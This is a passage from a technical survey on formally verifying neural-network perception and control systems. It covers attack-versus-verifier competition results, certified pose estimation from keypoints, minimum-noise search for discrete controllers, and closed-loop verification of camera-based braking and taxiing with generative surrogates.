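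All 1,007 of SuperSimple's refutations therefore came from a quick attack. On the 16 sets where SuperSimple settled at least one question, α,β-CROWN refuted 1,087, so the attack found about 93% as many. Excluding the sentence classifiers, which account for 662 refutations in each total, the figure is 81%.

Proofs depend far more on the slower methods. On the same 16 sets, SuperSimple proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,607, about three times as many. Splitting probably explains much of the difference, though only α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor.

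A few violations are very hard for attacks to find. SoundnessBench, a set of 60 questions, includes counterexamples that its designers hid from gradient-based attacks. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Networks that detect objects or estimate distance

Two sets in the competition come close to what a tracker needs. In one, a simplified version of the YOLO detector takes a 52 by 52 image, and the property requires it to keep detecting the same object in at least one box with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 66 of 72 cases and left six undecided. Such a proof rules out the kind of missed detection that attackers of the aerial tracker relied on, as long as the image change stays within the limit. However, the property as the organisers describe it doesn't restrict how far the box may move, so it may not exclude the shifted boxes that Jia and colleagues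 used.

The cGAN set concerns a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. A generative model produces the images, given a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The estimate must stay within a range slightly wider than the range of distances given to the generative model. This requirement failed on 12 of 21 questions, but either network may be at fault, since the generative model may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance.

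### Certifying an aircraft's pose from keypoints

A robot often needs an object's full pose, meaning its position in three dimensions and its rotation about three axes. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, studied a system that estimates the pose of a parked aeroplane from an overhead image. The work came from Changliu Liu's group at Carnegie Mellon University and from Boeing.

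The system marks 23 keypoints on the aircraft. For each one, a network produces a heatmap, a grid of scores whose peak shows where the keypoint probably is. A conventional algorithm, Perspective-n-Point, then finds the pose that best matches the keypoints to a 3D model of the aircraft.

The verifier has to show that the pose stays within set limits for every image in a region. Standard tools can't handle the pose calculation, so Luo and colleagues translate the limits on the pose into limits on the keypoints. For small errors, the relationship is roughly linear:

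δξ ≈ M δv

Here δv lists the horizontal and vertical errors of all the keypoints, δξ is the resulting pose error, and M depends on the image. The limits on δξ become linear limits on δv, and the method then sets a separate error limit for each keypoint.

For example, suppose an aircraft's estimated heading depends on the difference between the errors at its two wing tips, e₁ − e₂, and that this difference must not exceed 4 pixels in either direction. If the two errors can vary independently, the worst case is when they are in opposite directions, so each wing tip is allowed an error of up to 2 pixels.

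The last step turns this into a classification problem. The method divides the heatmap into patches, each as wide as the allowance permits, with one patch centred on the correct position. An allowance of 2 pixels gives patches 5 pixels wide. The method averages the scores in each patch, and the verifier checks that the correct patch always has the highest average. Existing verification tools can check this because each patch acts as a class label.

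Luo and colleagues applied the method to a network with 657,000 parameters that reads 64 by 64 images, and to one with 12 million that reads 256 by 256 images. They describe the larger one as about ten times the size of networks in earlier work.

The guarantee assumes that each heatmap has a single peak and is symmetrical around it. Most heatmaps from 3,000 original images and 4,000 altered ones fitted this description. But a proof requires the assumption to hold for every image in the region, and an image that misleads the network could well produce a second peak.

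The linear formula for the pose is also only an approximation. The researchers tested it on 3,000 images, trying 5,000 combinations of the largest permitted keypoint errors for each image and checking whether the pose stayed within its limits. With 46 coordinates, each image has about 70 trillion such combinations. So even if the verifier's result for the patches is a strict proof, the step from keypoints to pose was tested only on a sample.

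### Checking all the keypoints together

Checking each keypoint against a separate allowance can reject a network that works well. In the wing-tip example, if both keypoints move 3 pixels in the same direction, the difference between their errors is zero and the heading is still correct. But each keypoint has exceeded its allowance of 2 pixels, so the check fails.

Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, avoid this by checking all the keypoints at once. They first use an existing method to calculate a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce. They then use a mixed-integer program to search that set for heatmaps whose peaks together break the joint limit. If there are none, the network is robust.

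The binary variables in this program represent possible positions of a peak instead of the states of neurons. If each of 23 keypoints had a 64 by 64 heatmap, the program would need 94,208 binary variables, so Luo and Liu also describe ways to make the program smaller. They report high rates of successful proofs, including under strict limits where separate checks fail.

The method is sound but incomplete, because the calculated set usually contains some heatmaps that the network can't produce. The abstract calls any solution to the program a counterexample, but the body of the paper treats the result as unknown. The proof also covers only the keypoints, so if the joint limit comes from a linear approximation of the pose calculation, as in the 2024 study, that approximation needs separate justification.

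### Choosing which images to verify

A verifier can only check the set of images it is given. The usual choice is to let every pixel change by up to a fixed amount ε. This is easy to state and simplifies bound calculations because each pixel has its own range. In the robotics lecture *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, Liu (2023) argued that it is more practical to ask whether the pose error stays bounded when the camera moves or the lighting changes.

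A limit on how much each pixel may change describes these changes poorly. Suppose a cloud darkens every pixel by 20 grey levels out of 255. A limit of 20 includes the darkened image, but it also includes images in which each pixel gets lighter or darker independently, and some of those patterns may fool the network although no cloud could cause them. We would then learn little about clouds from a refutation. The competition's limit for the vision transformers was one grey level, which is too small to include the darkened image.

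Occlusion is worse, because a white speck on a black surface may cover only nine pixels but changes each one by 255 levels. A limit on pixel change that allows 255 levels at every pixel includes every possible image, and no useful network gives the same answer for all of them. Moving the camera has a similar effect at sharp edges, where a shift of one pixel can turn black into white.

Luo and colleagues instead start from an original image X₀ and several altered versions of it, X₁ to Xₙ. The verifier considers every weighted average of these images:

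X = w₀X₀ + w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The resulting set of images, called a convex hull, describes brightness changes well. One darker and one lighter version of an image are enough to include every level in between, as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white. The hull also has few dimensions. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 values, but a hull of five images has only four independent weights.

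The experiments covered brightness changes of 1 or 2 grey levels, changes in contrast, random 3 by 3 blocks, and pictures of vehicles and people pasted onto the airport scene. The hull is less convincing for the pasted objects, because averaging an image that contains a truck with one that doesn't gives a half-transparent truck, and no set of weights moves the truck a metre to the left. The images with solid trucks are the ones the researchers supplied, and a tester could check those by running the network once on each. The proof also covers the blends between them, which might represent haze or dust on the lens. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover movement of the object or the camera.

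The MetaRoom set in the competition does address camera movement. It uses a detailed 3D scan of a room to compute the range of values that each pixel takes as the camera moves. The movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A proof for that forward and backward movement covers 0.02 mm, so covering one centimetre would take 500 proofs, and allowing the camera to move sideways and turn as well would multiply the number. The ranges also treat pixels as independent, so they still include images that the camera could never take.

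Better geometry can make these ranges tighter. For a flat surface, a formula called a homography exactly relates two camera views. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives such formulas for all six ways a camera can move or turn, and uses them to calculate guaranteed limits for each pixel. It reports running up to 89% faster, with limits up to 7% tighter.

Whichever set of images a verifier uses, the proof usually applies only near the selected images. Liu contrasts robustness around sampled pictures of pandas with robustness for all pictures of pandas. The aircraft study started from 200 sampled images, and proofs for all 200 wouldn't cover the next image the camera takes. Verifying every new frame as it arrives would be hard to do in time, because the aerial video has a frame every 0.8 seconds and PyRAT needed one to three seconds even for networks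 with five inputs.

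## Searching in order of cost: proven minimum noise compared with attacks

The verifiers in the last section check properties of a single run of a network. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) puts a single-run verifier inside a search over sequences of steps. For a given starting state, the search finds the smallest sensor noise that can lead the system to an unsafe state, and proves that no smaller noise can. The paper also tests three published attacks on one of its systems, so we can measure how far the results of heuristic search are from the true minimum.

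### The least noise for each action

The method applies to controllers that choose from a fixed list of actions, such as pushing a cart left or right. At each step the network receives the state x plus a noise vector δ and picks an action a, and a simulator h computes the next state x′:

a = π(x + δ),  x′ = h(x, a)

The noise affects the next state only by changing which action the network picks. Every noise vector that makes the network pick "left" leads to the same next state, so the possible runs form a tree with one branch per action, even though the noise can take infinitely many values.

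Krish and colleagues scale each reading by its full range, so noise of 1% at a step means that all the readings can be off at once, each by up to 1% of its range. The noise of a run is the largest noise at any of its steps, whereas the attack cost in the tracker study is a sum over the steps.

In any state, the network picks one action without any noise. For each of the others, the algorithm searches for the smallest noise that would make the network pick it. It uses nnenum, the star-set verifier, to check whether any reading within a certain distance of the true one produces that action, then tries a smaller distance if one does and a larger distance if none does. This binary search works because a wider box of readings contains every narrower one, so if one distance is large enough to produce the action, every larger distance is too. Krish and colleagues found the smallest noise to within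 0.01% of the range, which takes about 14 calls to nnenum if the search starts from the full range.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes similar searches for the smallest image change that fools a classifier. Searches that use an attack give an upper bound on the size of this change, those that use an incomplete verifier give a lower bound, and those that use a complete verifier give both, up to the search tolerance.

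### Why the cheapest branch comes first

The algorithm keeps a list of branches that it has found but not yet followed, and always follows the one that needs the least noise. Suppose a run lasts two steps and the branches are as follows:

| From | Action | Noise needed | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | left | 0 | state A |
| start | right | 1.2% | state B |
| A | right | 0 | safe end |
| A | left | 2.0% | unsafe end |
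| B | left | 0 | safe end |
| B | right | 0.7% | unsafe end |

The algorithm begins with the noise-free run, left and then right, which ends safely. Of the remaining branches on the list, "right" from the start needs the least noise, 1.2%, and it leads to B. From B, the algorithm first tries "left", which ends safely, and then "right", which needs 0.7% and ends unsafely, so the search stops. This unsafe run needs noise of 1.2%, the larger of its two values. The algorithm never follows the branch at 2.0%.

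No unsafe run can need less than 1.2% noise. When the algorithm followed the 1.2% branch, it hadn't yet reached an unsafe state, so every unsafe run still had to go through some branch on the list, and none of those branches needed less than 1.2%. Krish and colleagues prove the general case by contradiction. If an unsafe run with less noise existed, each of its branches would need less noise than the branch that needs the most in the returned run. The algorithm would have followed all of those branches first and returned that run instead.

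An interrupted search is still useful for the same reason. As long as the search hasn't reached an unsafe state, the largest noise among the branches followed so far is a valid lower bound on the noise needed to cause a violation. If the search in the example stopped just after the 1.2% branch, it would not have found a violation, but it would have proved that none exists below 1.2%. An attack that runs out of time doesn't provide a lower bound.

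The published pseudocode mistakenly returns the noise of the last branch followed, which would be 0.7% in the example. The definition and the proof both use the maximum over the run, so anyone who reimplements the search should return that instead. The error can only make a system look less robust than it is.

*CROP* (2021) had already arranged a controller's runs in a search tree, with a queue that supplies the next noise level at which new branches appear. It uses the tree to certify a lower bound on the total reward a controller earns, and it relies on smoothing, which averages the network's outputs over randomly perturbed inputs. Krish and colleagues' claim that their approach is the first to provide certified guarantees is therefore too broad. However, their search works on the original network and returns the sequence of noisy readings that causes the failure.

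### How close the attacks came

The comparison with attacks used Cart Pole, a standard test problem in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The network reads the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and how fast it is turning. A run fails if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart goes too far to one side. With runs capped at 15 steps, the exact search found a minimum noise of 1.6%, which is an error of about 0.8 degrees in the pole's angle.

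The three attacks choose their noise in different ways. The "strategic" attack waits until the network strongly prefers one action over another, then alters the readings by projected gradient descent. The "critical point" attack uses a model that predicts future states to select a few consecutive steps. The third trains a second network to produce the noise, rewarding it whenever the controller does badly. Krish and colleagues gave each attack a noise limit, ran 50 trials and raised the limit:

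| Method | Lowest noise with any success | Lowest noise with success in every trial |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Learned attack | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Critical point attack | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Strategic attack | 14.7% | 23.9% |

An engineer who tested this controller only with the strategic attack could conclude that it withstands 14% noise, nearly nine times the level at which it can fail.

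The learned attack did far better, but it wasn't reliable near the minimum. Between 1.65% and 2.5%, some of its trials failed although a violation existed, so a tester who ran it once at 2% might have found no violation. The attack also can't show how close its result is to the minimum. Only the exact search shows that 1.65% was close and 13.2% was well above it.

The comparison is a little unfair to the two simpler attacks, which were designed to disturb as few steps as possible, not to use as little noise as possible. They disturbed about eight steps in a successful run, while the learned attack disturbed all 15. The exact search found violations with as few as six noisy steps, even though it was not designed to minimize that number.

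Exact methods have also outperformed attacks in tests on single images. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), a complete verifier with a limit of 20 minutes per image found more errors than projected gradient descent on every network tested. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) report in *E-Globe* that an exact formulation of the network gives markedly tighter upper bounds than projected gradient descent on handwritten digits and small photographs.

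But in the 2026 competition, a basic attack found about 93% as many violations as the winning verifier. The simpler attacks on Cart Pole fell much further short. One reason may be that an attack on a sequence has to choose which steps to target and which wrong action to aim for at each, as well as find a change that works. The measures also differ. The competition counts violations at a fixed limit, and an attack can do well on that count while badly overestimating the smallest change that would have worked.

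### From one starting state to many

Each proof covers a single starting state. To find the weakest point of a system, Krish and colleagues had to repeat the search from many states, which they did for four systems:

| System | Noisy readings | Actions | Lowest noise found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander (a simulated Moon landing) | 3 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 3 | 5 | 0.63% |
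| Cart Pole | 4 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Formation flight (Dubins Rejoin) | 4 | 16 | 7.2% |

The paper's abstract speaks of failures with noise under 1%, which is true of two of the four.

For the collision-avoidance system, the search runs backwards in time from a collision, with the other aircraft 500 feet away, and finds earlier states and advisories that could have led there. It stops when it reaches a safe starting state, where the network would have given two "clear of conflict" advisories in a row. There are far fewer collision states than possible starts, and a backward search needs no cap on the length of the run.

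The lowest noise that caused a collision, 0.63%, corresponds to an error of 385 feet in the distance to the other aircraft and 2.3 degrees in each of two angles. Krish and colleagues repeated the analysis with noise on only some of the readings. The minimum was 1.38%, or about 5 degrees, when only the angle to the other aircraft was noisy. It was 2.25% when only the other aircraft's relative heading was noisy, and more than 10% when only the distance was. If a designer can protect only one sensor, the angle sensor is therefore the best choice, since protecting it raises the minimum from 0.63% to 2.14% even if both other readings remain noisy.

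Collision states form a continuous range, so it is impossible to search from every one. Krish and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to earlier results and uses it to choose the next state. It needed about 110 searches to get close to the lowest known noise value, compared with more than 200 for random sampling. But it didn't consistently find that value, and settled on 0.65% instead of 0.63%. The minimum lies in a region where the required noise jumps abruptly between neighbouring states, while the statistical model assumes that it varies smoothly.

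The inner search is complete but the outer one is heuristic, so the combined result is only an upper bound on the noise that the system tolerates. The 0.63% figure is only the lowest value on a grid of collision states. Krish and colleagues write that no smaller noise will lead the aircraft into a collision, but the proofs establish this only for the states on the grid. They acknowledge elsewhere that the guarantee doesn't extend to the whole set.

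### What keeps the method small

The networks in these experiments read a few numbers, not images. Any complete verifier could in principle replace nnenum, but the search calls the verifier many times. A two-action tree with 15 steps has 32,767 states in which the network picks an action. Expanding the whole tree would take about a year and a half at 14 calls per state and 100 seconds per call, the time limit for several photograph classifiers in the competition. Searching in order of noise usually avoids most of the tree, but the amount avoided depends on how many branches need less noise than the answer.

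The search tree grows faster when the controller has more actions. The formation-flight controller originally produced continuous rudder and throttle commands, which Krish and colleagues reduced to four settings each. This gives up to 16 branches per state and about 10¹⁸ complete runs of 15 steps. When they replayed the noisy readings on the original continuous controller, the aircraft came close to the collision radius but never crossed it. The proven minimum therefore applies to the simplified controller. Finer settings would match the original more closely but make the tree larger.

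The guarantee also covers only runs up to the maximum length. In Cart Pole, noise below 1.6% can't cause a failure within 15 steps of the tested starting state, but it might cause one later.

A Kalman filter would cause a different problem by giving the search tree infinitely many branches. In these systems, the network uses each reading once and the next state depends only on the action, so noise vectors that lead to the same action share a branch. With a filter, every reading would affect the estimate, so those vectors would produce different estimates and need separate branches. The vehicle tracker avoids this because its attacker can only hide detections, which limits the filter to a short list of possible readings.

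### The tracker's tracks in order of cost

Huang and colleagues enumerated all 17 tracks in their scene, arguing that the tree "must be fully expanded" because the final deviation isn't known until a track ends. That is a good reason not to discard a track as harmless halfway through. But a search can still postpone a track whose attack cost is already high, because the cost so far is known at every step.

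Hiding a detection never has a negative cost, so a track's total cost never decreases as the track is extended. The search can therefore always extend the unfinished track with the lowest cost so far. When a track reaches the end of the attack, the search runs the filter to the end of the clip and checks the deviation. The first track that breaks the limit has the lowest cost of all such tracks, because every unfinished track costs at least as much. This is the same argument as for minimum noise, except that the cost is a sum instead of a maximum.

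In the published scene, which has a limit of 120 on total deviation, the search would complete three tracks: the original at a cost of 0, track 10 at 3.10 and track 11 at 6.81. Track 11 is the first to break the limit, so the search would stop there and leave the other 14 tracks unfinished. It gives the same answer as full enumeration and also finds the representative track, which is the last harmless one before the violation. If the question were only whether a violation is possible within a budget of 6, the search could stop after two tracks, once the lowest cost among the unfinished tracks exceeds 6.

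Adopting the nearest detection adds nothing to a track's cost, so any unfinished track can continue to the end without becoming more costly. Ties aside, every partial track that the search extends is therefore the beginning of a track that it completes, so completing three tracks with three attacked steps each takes at most nine steps along the tree.

The saving could be much larger for long attacks. Suppose that every departure from the nearest detection costs at least 3.10, the lowest non-zero cost in the table, and that the cheapest harmful attack still costs 6.81. Tracks up to that cost can then contain at most two departures. At the scene's average of about 2.6 choices per step, the number of such tracks is roughly:

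| Attacked steps | All tracks | Tracks with at most two departures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 13 |
| 20 | 160 million | 500 |
| 30 | 2 trillion | 1,100 |

The last column is probably too high, since the real scene had three tracks up to that cost, not 13. With a fixed number of departures, the number of tracks grows with the square of the attack's length instead of exponentially. The limit of around 30 attacked frames therefore applies to listing every track. In a scene like this, a search for the lowest-cost harmful track could handle much longer attacks.

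This is consistent with the NP-completeness result. If the harmful attack with the least noise needs many departures, the number of tracks with less noise again grows exponentially. The search is therefore fast only on fragile trackers. On the improved tracker, where no harmful track exists, it would have to search the whole tree unless the user set a budget.

An ordered search would help less with resilience. Like the cost, the largest deviation so far never decreases along a track, so the search could use it instead. But the first track that fails to recover has a maximum deviation of 53.65, and 11 of the 17 tracks have lower maximums, so the search would have to complete 12 tracks before it stopped.

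A guarantee would still need certified bounds in place of DeepFool's figures, and a binary search like the one Krish and colleagues use for actions could supply them. Searching in order of cost would limit these slow calculations to detections near the tracks the search extends.

Full enumeration is still useful in design. A search that stopped at track 11 would not have shown that some higher-cost attacks let the tracker recover, or that others make it follow vehicles more than 900 pixels away.

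## Verifying the camera, network and controller together

The controllers in the search for minimum noise take a few numbers as input, so a verifier could calculate each next state from the current state and the action. With a camera, the verifier also needs to know which images are possible in each state, and no equation gives that set. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022), a study of landing an aircraft by camera, describes the lack of a model relating states to images as a central challenge.

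### A network that stands in for the camera

A closed-loop proof has to cover the images at every position the robot might reach, not only those near one photograph. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of all images that show a car 5 metres ahead. These images vary with the weather, the car's appearance and everything else on the road, so nobody can define them as a set of pixel values.

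A surrogate avoids the problem by replacing the camera with a generative network. This network takes the state and a few extra numbers, called latents, that account for everything else that affects the image. The verifier only has to cover the images that the network can produce. The surrogate's output is the controller's input, so the two can be joined into one network that maps the state and latents to an action. The proof covers the surrogate, and whether it also holds for the real camera depends on how closely the surrogate matches the camera.

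Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. (The Katz of *Reluplex* is a different researcher.) Their system steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 m/s in a flight simulator, using a camera on the wing. The state has two variables, the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. A network estimates both from each image, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle:

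φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

The aircraft then moves according to

p′ = p + v Δt sin θ,  θ′ = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

where v is the speed, Δt the time step and L the distance between the front and back wheels.

The surrogate is a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. One generates an image for a given state, and the other classifies images as real or generated. Katz and colleagues used 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, each shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The verification tools couldn't handle the resulting generator, so they trained a simpler ReLU network to imitate it. Joining this network to the controller reduced the inputs from 128 pixels to four numbers, two state values and two latent values.

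The closed-loop proof divided the state space into a 128 by 128 grid of cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles over all the cell's states and latents. The motion equations turned these into a box of possible next states, and every cell that the box touched counted as a successor. The cells and their successors form a finite graph, and a cell is safe if no path from it leads off the runway. A cell marked unsafe may still be safe, because the boxes may include states that the aircraft can't reach.

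The proof showed that if the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it stays on the runway. If that error is less than 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there.

### Errors that build up from step to step

Cai and colleagues identified two reasons why this method overestimates where the aircraft can go. One is that it bounds the steering separately from the state. For example, if the heading error is between 0 and 10 degrees and the controller always removes half of it, the next error is between 0 and 5 degrees. But the method treats the correction as any value from 0 to 5 degrees, regardless of the error. It therefore includes large corrections to small errors and gets a range from −5 to 10 degrees, which is three times as wide as the true range.

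The other reason is that the method rounds the result up to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues used a second benchmark, in which a car must brake for a stationary vehicle, to show how badly this rounding can affect the result. The state is the distance d, up to 60 m, and the speed v, up to 30 m/s. A network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 image, and the controller uses that estimate and the true speed to set the brakes 20 times a second. The grid has 100 by 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

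In the safest cell, the car is nearly 60 m from the obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 m/s. Even without braking, drag would stop it within three steps and about 3 cm. But after one step, the car may have moved slightly into the next cell and still be moving. The method then treats every state in that cell as possible, including one where the car is at the edge nearest the obstacle and moving at the full 0.3 m/s. Repeating this moves the car 60 cm closer at each step, until it appears to hit the obstacle after about five seconds. With one-step analysis, Cai and colleagues couldn't prove any cell safe.

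Two changes made the analysis more precise. The first added the motion equations to the joined network, so that the verifier keeps track of which steering goes with which state. The second unrolled the loop, chaining copies of the network to cover two or three steps before rounding. On the taxiing benchmark, the first change shrank the region where the aircraft eventually settles from 661 cells to 383, and adding two-step unrolling shrank it to 240. The two-step analysis took 3,955 hours of computing, compared with 51 for the one-step analysis.

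On the braking benchmark, two-step analysis proved 384 cells safe, and three-step analysis proved 2,669 safe. Simulations with 5,000 random starts per cell found failures in another 3,463, which left 3,868 undecided. Unrolling more steps made the network too large to analyse in a practical time.

A controller that acted less often was easier to verify. At 5 decisions a second instead of 20, simulations found 4.4% more failing cells, but only 3.5% of the grid remained undecided instead of 38.7%. The car moves further between decisions, so rounding to whole cells adds relatively less error. (The paper's appendix seems to have swapped the labels for 5 and 20 decisions a second.)

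### Surrogates without random latents

A GAN's latents have no physical meaning, so it is hard to say what range a proof should cover. Katz and colleagues narrowed their range from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced flawed images near the edges. Cai and colleagues limited the four latents of the braking surrogate to ±0.01, although by the network's specification they follow a standard normal distribution. A random draw of all four would fall inside this range about four times in a billion, so the proof covers hardly any of the variation the surrogate was designed to produce.

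Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the latents, so their surrogate produces exactly one image for each state. In tests on four control problems, it matched the real camera more closely than a GAN did, and the verifier's bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. The camera and controller networks still accounted for most of the remaining looseness in the bounds, between 67% and 78% on average.

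The surrogate produces only one image for each state, so it can't represent changes in lighting. It is also trained to produce images that make the controller act as it does on real ones. This makes the surrogate more accurate in the ways that affect that controller, but a designer who changes the controller may have to train a new surrogate.

A geometric model can replace a learned image generator. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides a scene into parts and calculates how each one moves with the state. For a robot with two linked arms, the first arm rotates about a fixed point and the second about the end of the first. The method bounds every pixel of each part over a range of angles, then layers the parts into a complete image. These bounds are guaranteed for the scene as defined, without the approximation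 error of a learned generator.

Estornell and colleagues' method handled colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 values. Bounding one set of images at that size took 4 to 26 seconds, depending on the scene. The bounds on future states were useful for several steps but loosened over time. The method also needs a scene that separates cleanly into parts with known motion, so it is better suited to simulated scenes than to real streets.

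### Deciding all 10,000 braking cells

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande and colleagues returned to the braking benchmark with the same greyscale GAN and decided every cell. They proved 6,536 cells safe and refuted 3,464. Their procedure starts with the cheapest check and passes on only what it can't settle:

1. **Sampling.** The procedure simulates 5,000 random starts in each cell, followed by a targeted search for failures. If the car hits the obstacle in any run, the whole cell counts as unsafe, although it may also contain safe states.
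2. **Forward bounds.** For each remaining cell, it bounds the possible images, then the braking, then the next distance and speed, and repeats this for up to 238 steps. The cell is safe if the car has certainly stopped before it could have reached the obstacle.
3. **Refinement.** If the bounds are too loose, the procedure adjusts the relaxations and splits the cell into as many as 36 smaller ones, or 144 in three difficult cases. All of them must pass.
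4. **Multi-step analysis.** It unrolls several steps and bounds them together, as Cai and colleagues did.
5. **Backward analysis.** It works back from the collision to find every state that might lead there, and checks that the forward bounds exclude them.

Backward analysis helps because forward bounds loosen with every step. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes the basic rule, which is to split the run into F forward steps and B backward steps and check that the forward and backward sets don't overlap at the step where the two analyses meet. Suppose the forward bounds show that after two seconds the car is at least 8 m away and moving at no more than 6 m/s. Without any braking, the car slows by 2.53 m/s every second, so it would stop within about 7.3 m. No state inside the forward bounds can then lead to a collision, so the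 verifier doesn't need to compute bounds beyond two seconds.

For this to be sound, both sets can include extra states but must not omit any. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the states that may reach a region from those that must. Ruling out a collision requires a backward set that includes every state that may lead to one.

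The breakdown by method was as follows, with the colour version of the benchmark alongside:

| Result | Greyscale, GAN surrogate | Colour, new surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by sampling | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Proved by forward bounds | 2,208 | 305 |
| Proved after refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Proved by multi-step analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Proved by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |
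| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

Multi-step analysis, which made the earlier proofs possible, settled only three cells, and Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why. They also don't claim that their proofs are sound against rounding errors in the software that calculates the bounds.

The full greyscale run took 1,043 GPU-hours. Akinwande and colleagues compare this with 374 for the earlier study, but the comparison is rough because Cai and colleagues combined times from different kinds of machines. Their appendix also gives the 374 hours for a controller that acts 10 times a second, while the 3,868 undecided cells belong to the version that acts 20 times a second. The new procedure needed less than 10 GPU-hours for the 2,669 cells that the earlier one had proved, which is a better indication of progress.

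### What the complete analysis added to sampling

Sampling found all 3,464 failing cells, and the rest of the procedure found no others. The earlier simulations had missed only one. The new count includes any cells found by the targeted search, so random sampling alone may have missed a few.

Attacks did much worse on Cart Pole, where two of the three did not get close to the minimum noise. The braking search was easier because it only had to find a bad starting state, and many cells contain a lot of them. The latents hardly mattered because their range was so narrow. So for braking, the proofs took GPU-hours and revealed no new failures, but they did establish that no others existed.

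The last 20% of grid cells took about 880 GPU-hours, or 26 minutes each, while the first 80% took about 160 GPU-hours, or just over a minute each.

Many of the other cells are easy for a reason that has nothing to do with the camera. The car slows by 2.53 m/s every second without braking and by 7.93 m/s at full braking. From these figures, simple mechanics divides the grid into three groups. The counts are original estimates, not results from the study:

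- In about 3,770 cells, the car stops in time even if the controller never brakes.
- About 3,310 cells contain a state from which even full braking can't prevent a collision.
- In the other 2,920 or so, the outcome depends on the controller.

Akinwande and colleagues refuted about 150 more cells than would have failed under full braking, so the brakes' limits, rather than network errors, explain nearly all the failures.

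The first group is almost exactly as large as the set of 3,774 cells that backward analysis settled on the greyscale version. The two may well contain the same cells, though the published breakdown doesn't confirm it. If they do, none of the 2,669 proofs by Cai and colleagues at 20 decisions a second depended on what the camera saw, because backward analysis also settled all the cells those proofs covered.

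### Colour images and attention layers

Cai and colleagues also built a colour version of the benchmark, with attention layers in both the surrogate and the perception network. Attention lets a network compare distant parts of an image, but it multiplies together quantities that depend on the input, and the products are hard to bound. At 10 decisions a second, three-step analysis took about 3,600 GPU-hours and left 7.8% of the cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues found that at 20 decisions a second, the problem didn't fit in the memory of an H100, a large data-centre GPU.

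They therefore replaced both networks. Their new surrogate, which they call a stochastic world model, has one latent with a physical meaning, the height of the sun from 0 to 90 degrees. The state determines where things appear in the image. The latent z only rescales and shifts a layer's values h:

h′ = (1 + γ(z)) h + β(z)

Changing z can make the scene lighter or darker without moving the obstacle. The proof covers any sun height at every step, even a jump from dawn to noon between two frames, so it includes lighting changes that wouldn't happen in reality. It doesn't cover rain, fog or a different vehicle ahead.

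With this surrogate and a convolutional perception network, the procedure decided 8,175 of the 10,000 cells in 550 GPU-hours. It had not started on 1,822 of the other 1,825. Akinwande and colleagues expect a complete run to take about 3,600 GPU-hours if the remaining cells are as difficult as those on the greyscale version.

The figure of over 80% is less impressive without the easy cells. If the proved cells include all of the roughly 3,770 that need no braking, only about 900 of the proofs depend on the controller. Those proofs and the roughly 190 refuted cells together cover a little over a third of the cells where the controller matters.

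A separate test measured the cost of attention. Akinwande and colleagues gave each of three perception networks about 10 GPU-hours, starting on the same block of cells:

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved | Minutes per cell | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 | 0.38 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 11 | 0.38 m |
| Attention network from the benchmark | 1.73 million | 10 | 58 | 0.17 m |

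Attention roughly doubled the verification time for networks of similar size and accuracy. The largest network was more than twice as accurate as the others but took about 12 times as long to verify per cell as the convolutional one. A designer who wants a proof therefore has a reason to choose a network that measures distance less accurately.

### How closely surrogates match the camera

Katz and colleagues checked their surrogate by using a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image that the generator could produce. If some training images have no close match, the proof omits some of what the camera captures. The check showed that one candidate generator had not learned the dashes on the centre line. For the generator they chose, the worst match had a slight error in the angle of the runway's edge line.

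Akinwande and colleagues instead compared surrogate images with simulator frames taken in the same state. One of their measures is the root mean square error, a typical difference per pixel. The other is structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images:

| Benchmark | Surrogate | Typical pixel error, out of 255 | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN from Katz and colleagues, simplified | 10 | 0.85 |
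| Taxiing | best world model | 8 | 0.90 |
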